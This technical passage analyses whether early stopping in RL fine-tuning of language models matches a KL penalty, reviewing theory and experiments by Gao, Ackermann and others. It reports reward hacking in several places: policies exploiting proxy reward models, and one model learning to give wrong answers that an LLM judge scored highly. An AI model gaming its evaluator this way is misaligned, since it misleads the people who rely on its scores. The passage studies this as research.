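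Chung and colleagues tested this with two options worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The runs ended at the worse option 5%, 14% and 22% of the time, with the highest rate at the largest step size. Choosing the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient solves the problem with two options but not always with three. With rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, that baseline can fall below 0.7, and the policy can then converge to the second-best option. A baseline between the two highest rewards guarantees convergence to the best option even though it makes the gradient noisier, but choosing one requires knowing roughly what the best reward is.

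Another solution is to sample from a different distribution that gives every option a large enough probability and correct for the difference. Chung and colleagues prove that this works with any bounded baseline, but for a language model nearly all the samples would be nonsense.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the policy's current expected reward is a good enough baseline, provided that the step size is proportional to the sampled response's probability and to the distance of its reward from the expected reward. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. Lower variance cannot explain why the method works, because the variance of the gradient is still unbounded. The probability in the step size cancels the division by the same probability in the gradient estimate, so on average a common response gets a larger push than a rare one with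 the same reward, as it does under the ordinary gradient. The method reliably finds the best response, but it no longer follows the tilting path.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a sampled run with the ordinary gradient converges to the best response with probability 1 at any constant step size. The theorem assumes that every response has a different expected reward, which isn't true of pass/fail rewards, and it doesn't establish how long convergence takes. Chung and colleagues found that ordinary gradients could also stay near a worse option for a long time.

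All of these results concern the limiting behavior of a run that never stops. An early-stopped run only has to stay close to the exact tilt for a limited time. In a small bandit, small steps and many samples can keep it close, even though the same algorithm might eventually fail if it kept running.

### Fitting the tilt from a few samples

Some developers aim for the exact tilt directly. Policy mirror descent penalizes each step's KL divergence from the previous policy with coefficient $\tau$, so its exact solution is a natural gradient step of size $1/\tau$:

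$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=\frac{r(y)}\tau-\log Z_t.$$

The model can learn this by regression, with the right side as the target for each sampled response. But $Z_t$, the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over all responses, has to be estimated from the same few samples.

Suppose the success rate on a prompt is 1%, $\tau=0.1$, and the model samples 16 responses. The exact step would make every wrong answer about 220 times less likely. But 85% of the time, none of the 16 is correct, and the estimated step would change nothing. If one is correct, the estimated step would make the sampled wrong answers about 1,470 times less likely.

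*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a shortcut used for the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2. The shortcut replaces $\log Z_t$ with the average reward divided by $\tau$, which is much easier to estimate. In the case with one correct answer, the targets with this shortcut only about halve the probabilities of the wrong answers.

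For large $\tau$ (small steps), the two versions nearly agree. For small $\tau$, they differ even with unlimited samples, because no probability distribution can meet all the new targets at once. Xu and colleagues prove that the best compromise solves a problem with an extra penalty on the $\chi^2$ divergence, the average squared difference between the probability ratio and 1. This penalty is largest for responses whose probability rises a lot.

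If a prompt starts at a success rate of 10% and $\tau=0.1$, the exact step raises it to 99.96%, and the shortcut raises it to about 75%. With pass/fail rewards, the shortcut still produces a tilt, since all correct answers gain by the same factor, but its strength is 3.3 instead of 10. This strength depends on the initial success rate, so $\beta$ differs between prompts. With three or more reward values, the log-ratio is generally no longer linear in the reward, so the policy leaves the path.

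Xu and colleagues report that the shortcut trained more stably on mathematical reasoning and outperformed standard GRPO. With only a few samples per prompt, a weaker step that can be estimated reliably may well be better than a poor estimate of the exact step.

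## Experiments comparing training duration with a KL penalty

Experiments on language models support only part of the equivalence between early stopping and a KL penalty. In the best-known experiment, runs with and without a penalty had the same gold reward at a given KL divergence but different proxy rewards, so they must have reached different policies. Later experiments found differences in the gold reward too, although most of these experiments changed several things at once.

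### What to measure

If a penalized run and an unpenalized run both follow the tilting path, they pass through the same policies, so they must have the same proxy and gold rewards at equal KL. This prediction is about averages, which are easy to measure.

The theory also predicts that, within a prompt, the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is linear in the proxy reward, with slope $1/\beta$ for a converged penalized run and $\eta T$ for an exact unpenalized run. One can check this by sampling responses to a single prompt from both the trained model and the reference, so that the scores cover a wide range, and plotting each response's log-ratio against its score. Other prompts should give parallel lines, because they share the slope but have different normalizing constants.

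This plot is much more sensitive than a comparison of averages. In the three-response example, the ordinary gradient run loses little expected reward early on, but its log-ratios are already far from a straight line. For direct preference optimization (DPO), the test needs a separate reward model because DPO's implied reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, up to a constant, so plotting the log-ratio against it always gives a straight line.

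Averages can still show how far a policy is from the path. Take any policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_s$ be the tilt with the same expected proxy reward. The identity behind the optimality proof then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_s).$$

If a policy has more KL than its reward requires, the excess equals its divergence from the tilt. For pass/fail rewards, the required KL depends only on the success rates before and after training. Raising the success rate on a prompt from 20% to 50% requires a KL of 0.22. If the measured KL on that prompt is 3, the other 2.78 comes from changes that did not affect the success rate, such as favouring some correct answers over others.

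### Same gold reward, different proxy reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic comparison of training duration with a KL penalty. Human judgments are expensive, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They marked the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred, kept 10% of the pairs for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policies were GPT-3 models that they fine-tuned on human demonstrations and then trained with PPO against a proxy.

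Most of their runs had no KL penalty. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, and they could fit it with the formula

$$R=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where the reference is the policy at the start of PPO. The formula peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $a$, so a run could move further before the gold reward fell. The fit can't hold very close to the start, as Gao and colleagues note, because its slope there is infinite. The square-root bound on reward gains also rules out an infinite slope, provided that the gold reward has sub-Gaussian tails.

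They then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. With a larger penalty the gold reward levelled off earlier, but the relation between gold reward and KL stayed the same. They concluded that the penalty's effect on the gold reward was like that of early stopping.

At the same KL, however, the proxy reward was higher in the penalized runs. Every policy on the tilting path has the highest possible proxy reward for its KL, so the unpenalized runs must have been off the path. Limits on what the network can represent don't explain the gap. Both kinds of run trained the same network, so it could represent a policy with a higher proxy reward at that KL than the unpenalized one.

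The size of the gap gives a minimum distance from the path. Suppose the unpenalized run needs a KL of 40 to reach a proxy reward that the penalized run reaches at 30. The tilt with that reward has a KL of at most 30, so by the identity above the unpenalized policy diverges from it by at least 10. The gap doesn't show how the two differ. The unpenalized policy could even be an exact tilt on each prompt, because tilts whose strengths differ between prompts give a lower average reward than a single strength would at the same KL. The result also doesn't show that the penalized runs were on the path, only that they were closer to it, since they reached the same proxy reward with less KL.

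A comparison with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, supports the same conclusion. The KL of best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is only about 10 even for $n=60{,}000$. Gao and colleagues found that PPO reached a far higher KL than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimization. They point out that some changes to a policy raise the KL without raising either reward, and a run that makes many such changes will be far from the tilting path. This comparison is weaker in one respect, because a network might be unable to represent the best-of-$n$ policy.

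### How KL grew with the number of steps

Without a penalty, the KL in these experiments grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. This fits the theory, because the KL on the tilting path is about $\tfrac12s^2\sigma^2$ near the start, and $s$ is proportional to the number of steps.

Quadratic growth in the KL also fits almost any other method that keeps moving in one direction. If every step adds the same vector $u$ to the log-probabilities, the KL after $T$ steps is about $\tfrac12T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$, whatever $u$ is. In the three-response example, the KL starts out as $0.225\,t^2$ under the natural gradient and $0.024\,t^2$ under the ordinary gradient, even though the ordinary gradient leaves the path of KL-regularized optima immediately. Quadratic growth does rule out a run of mostly random steps, because the KL would then grow only in proportion to $T$.

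The experiments also give little reason to think that one could infer $\beta$ from the number of steps. After the same number of steps, a policy with 6 billion parameters had a lower KL than one with 1.2 billion. This difference is compatible with the theory, because the KL at a given tilt depends on how much the scores vary. But in the exact theory, doubling every reward doubles the tilt, whereas Gao and colleagues remark that rescaling the proxy reward probably has no effect on their runs, because the Adam optimizer is insensitive to the scale of the loss.

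### Why the gold rewards agreed

The theory predicts equal gold reward at equal KL because both methods should reach the same policy. Here the policies were different, so that can't be why the gold rewards matched. The penalized runs gained extra proxy reward but no extra gold reward, which widened the gap between the two, and Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs. They note that PPO already limits how far the policy moves from its recent versions, and say they don't know why this seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. One possibility is that a penalized run takes more steps to reach a given KL, giving the policy more chances to exploit errors in the proxy.

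The agreement can't hold for every reward model. If the proxy were perfect, the penalized runs' higher proxy reward at the same KL would mean higher gold reward too. The penalty should therefore start to help as proxies improve, unless the gap in proxy reward between penalized and unpenalized runs disappears. Repeating the penalty experiment with proxies of different accuracy would test this.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default PPO settings and varied the penalty for only one combination of model sizes.

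The penalty's practical effect also depends on how developers decide when to stop training. In these experiments, the penalty made no difference to the gold reward when training stopped at a fixed KL. It would make a difference if training stopped at a target proxy reward, because the penalized run reaches any given proxy reward at a lower KL. Stopping at that lower KL gives a lower gold reward if the gold reward has not yet peaked, and a higher one if it has passed its peak.

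*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a reason to care about the policy itself as well as its average gold reward. It discusses the hypothesis that RLHF turns a pre-trained model into a predictor of text that meets some condition, rather than an agent that pursues reward, and suggests that KL regularization may help preserve the model's general ability to predict. With a pass/fail reward, a very strong tilt gives the reference distribution conditioned on passing. Early stopping may not preserve this distribution as well as the penalty does, because the results on proxy reward mean we can't assume that the two methods give the same policies. Even a perfect tilt wouldn't settle the hypothesis, which concerns how the model computes its outputs as well as which outputs it gives.

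### Stopping early with and without a tuned penalty

Ackermann and colleagues compared early stopping with a tuned penalty more directly. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results. They stopped every run early according to its win rate during training. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

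| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty, early stopping | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, early stopping | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

The unpenalized run did worse than the penalized run at all three sizes, by 4 to 9 percentage points. In the exact theory, an unpenalized run with a good stopping rule should do at least as well, because it passes through every policy that a penalized run reaches.

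Several things besides a departure from the path may have contributed to the difference between the penalized and unpenalized runs. Ackermann and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ for the two smaller models and two for the largest, and choosing the best of several noisy runs favours the penalty. An unpenalized run also moves faster, so it can pass its best policy between two checks. Scores varied widely too, with the penalized runs ranging from 25.1% to 38.5% when the whole procedure was repeated for the 1.5B model, including the initial fine-tuning and the reward model. But the unpenalized and penalized runs in each column started from the same model and used the same reward model, so this variation affects the comparison less than the range suggests.

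Noise complicates comparisons between runs even at equal KL. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) tested PPO and an alternative that learns the value of each token, varying the penalty coefficient to get final policies at different divergences. Proxy reward always rises with KL along the tilting path, but the measured rewards did not rise steadily, which the paper attributes to statistical noise in training. One run of each method is therefore not enough to show whether the two have the same frontier.

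### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

Reference resets provide another test. If each round of training converges, the theory predicts that $k$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ and a reset after each round lead to the same policy as one long run with coefficient $\beta/k$.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the gold reward. They trained with a version of GRPO that takes one gradient step per batch and does not divide by the spread of rewards. They also tried resets with DPO. The gold reward model compared each summary with a reference summary, which gave these win rates:

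| Model | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO with a fixed penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points in three of the four models and made almost no difference in the fourth. For Pythia 1B, none of the fixed penalties tested matched the resets in the comparison of gold reward against KL.

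For DPO, the differences ranged from −1.4 to +1.8 points. This is closer to the theory, which predicts that resets help neither method with a tuned $\beta$. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help GRPO by avoiding narrow peaks in the reward model, and that DPO gains little because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

They also compared the two procedures round by round on Pythia 1B. One run reset its reference every 200 steps. The other kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, so in theory both had the same optimum at the end of every round. The falling coefficient did better than a fixed one but worse than the resets.

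Part of this difference could arise even in the exact bandit, because the argument assumes that every round converges. With $\beta=1$, steps of size 0.1 and ten steps per round, the run with resets has a tilt of 3.26 after five rounds, while the run with a coefficient of $1/i$ in round $i$ has a tilt of only 2.73, because convergence is slower under a weaker penalty. The two runs would still be on the same path, so comparing them at equal KL would remove the difference.

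Another of their results is harder to explain in this way. They trained Pythia 1B once with a fixed $\beta=0.06$ and once with $\beta=0.3$ and resets every 200 steps. At step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. It had completed six rounds by then, so the matching coefficient would be $0.3/6=0.05$, a little below the 0.06 they used. If both policies were on the tilting path, similar proxy rewards would mean similar policies and therefore similar gold rewards. Gao and colleagues had instead found equal gold rewards and different proxy rewards.

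Ackermann and colleagues attribute the higher gold reward to the flatness of the solution. In each round, the gradient was large just after the reset and shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the policy became less sensitive to small changes in its parameters, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. Two other results fit this account. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL, and penalizing the size of the gradient directly, without a KL penalty, won 59.2% of comparisons for the 3B model on AlpacaFarm, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty.

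The penalty itself may also have contributed to the difference. The experiment used the standard KL estimate in its training software and put it in the loss. If this is the usual GRPO estimate, its gradient is that of the reverse divergence, as Zhang and Ba showed, and resets are no longer equivalent to a smaller coefficient. In the three-response example, two converged rounds with $\beta=1$ would end at (0.10, 0.15, 0.75), with an expected reward of 1.64, while a single run with $\beta=0.5$ would end at (0.14, 0.14, 0.71), with an expected reward of 1.57. The experiment therefore shows that resets and weaker penalties can differ in practice, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from flatness.

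### An early penalty that is later removed

In the exact bandit, a KL penalty that applies only at the start of training delays the run and has no other effect. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty in *RETOOLSQL*, where they trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model, to turn questions into database queries. One run had no penalty, and the other used $\beta=0.005$ for the first 40 steps, $\beta=0.001$ for the next 40, and none after that.

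The model trained with the early penalty was 2.09 percentage points more accurate when it gave its single most likely answer and 1.96 points more accurate when it took a vote over 16 samples. Without the penalty, the entropy of the model's outputs collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. With it, entropy fell half as fast and accuracy was still improving after step 100.

The theory predicts almost no effect from penalties this small. If each step adds 0.1 to the tilt, the whole schedule delays the run by about 0.6 of a step. A delay also can't explain why the unpenalized run stalled, since on the tilting path that run would have reached the same accuracy slightly earlier.

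Sampling is a more likely explanation. Kakkar and colleagues trained on groups of 16 attempts at the same question and discarded a group if all its attempts were equally correct or equally wrong. When the model's outputs become too similar, few groups are left to learn from. The paper reports this problem in its 31-billion-parameter model, where typically only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups in a step had any variation in reward. With a penalty that keeps outputs varied for longer, fewer groups would be discarded.

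The difference in accuracy may also be partly chance. The test set has 1,534 questions, so 2.09 points is about 32 questions, and the sampling error at an accuracy near 68% is about 1.2 points. Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but results also vary with the random seed used in training. The entropy curves are stronger evidence that the runs differed. Plotting accuracy against KL for several runs of each kind would show whether the two kinds differ in more than speed.

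### Rewards that a program can check

Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as recent models trained without a KL penalty on rewards that a program can check, and Kimi K2 as one trained with the penalty. The main argument for dropping it is that whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how far the model has moved from its starting point, so the penalty only holds back learning.

*Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write code for graphics processors and tried a KL penalty with $\beta=0.001$ to stop it from producing repetitive nonsense. The reward levelled off with the penalty on, so the developers removed it and clipped large gradients instead. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests on school mathematics problems, a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with $\beta=0.05$. The 1.5B model reached 72.9% without the penalty and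 72.4% with it.

The result changed when a second language model, rather than a program, scored the answers. Without a KL penalty, the 1.5B model learned to give wrong answers that the judge scored highly, and its true accuracy fell to 1.9%. With the penalty, it reached 55.5%. Both figures come from the end of training, so they don't show that early stopping would have failed. In the corresponding 0.5B runs without the penalty, true accuracy peaked early and then declined, and stopping at the peak would have avoided much of the decline.

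Long unpenalized runs can lose some of their early gains even with a reliable checker. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on harder mathematics problems and grouped the test questions by the original model's accuracy on similar ones. In the hardest group, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. In the easiest group, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9% over the same steps. If every prompt followed its own tilting path, the success rate would not fall on any prompt, so the decline may come from the parameters that prompts share. Early stopping is one way to limit the decline.

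Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Up RL* for keeping a small KL penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following, with $\beta=0.0001$. In their view, removing the penalty makes most sense for a base model that has had no supervised fine-tuning, because it has to change a lot. Their model could already reason coherently, so they preferred to keep it close to its starting point. In their tests, entropy dropped sharply without the penalty. Adding it reduced the drop, though raising the upper clipping limit also helped.

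They found that the KL penalty could dominate the loss as training went on, so they periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. The final model beat the original by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 13.9 on coding.

In the exact theory, such a small coefficient has almost no effect. For a pass/fail reward and a prompt that starts at a 1% success rate, the KL on the tilting path can't exceed 4.6, so with $\beta=0.0001$ the penalty is at most 0.0005, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the penalty did limit progress, the model had probably moved much further from its reference than the reward required. The form of the penalty may also matter, because *Scaling Up RL* uses the estimator whose gradient is that of the reverse divergence, which penalizes dropping responses more strongly than the usual KL penalty does.

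The effect of the resets is also hard to isolate because, at various points in training, the developers also added data, changed the reward, doubled the number of samples per prompt and extended the maximum response length. The first reset offers the cleanest comparison. When they continued the first run without a reset, its score on programming problems dropped sharply, but when they reset and kept the same settings, validation scores kept improving. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's running averages, and with a penalty this weak, this may have helped more than changing the reference.
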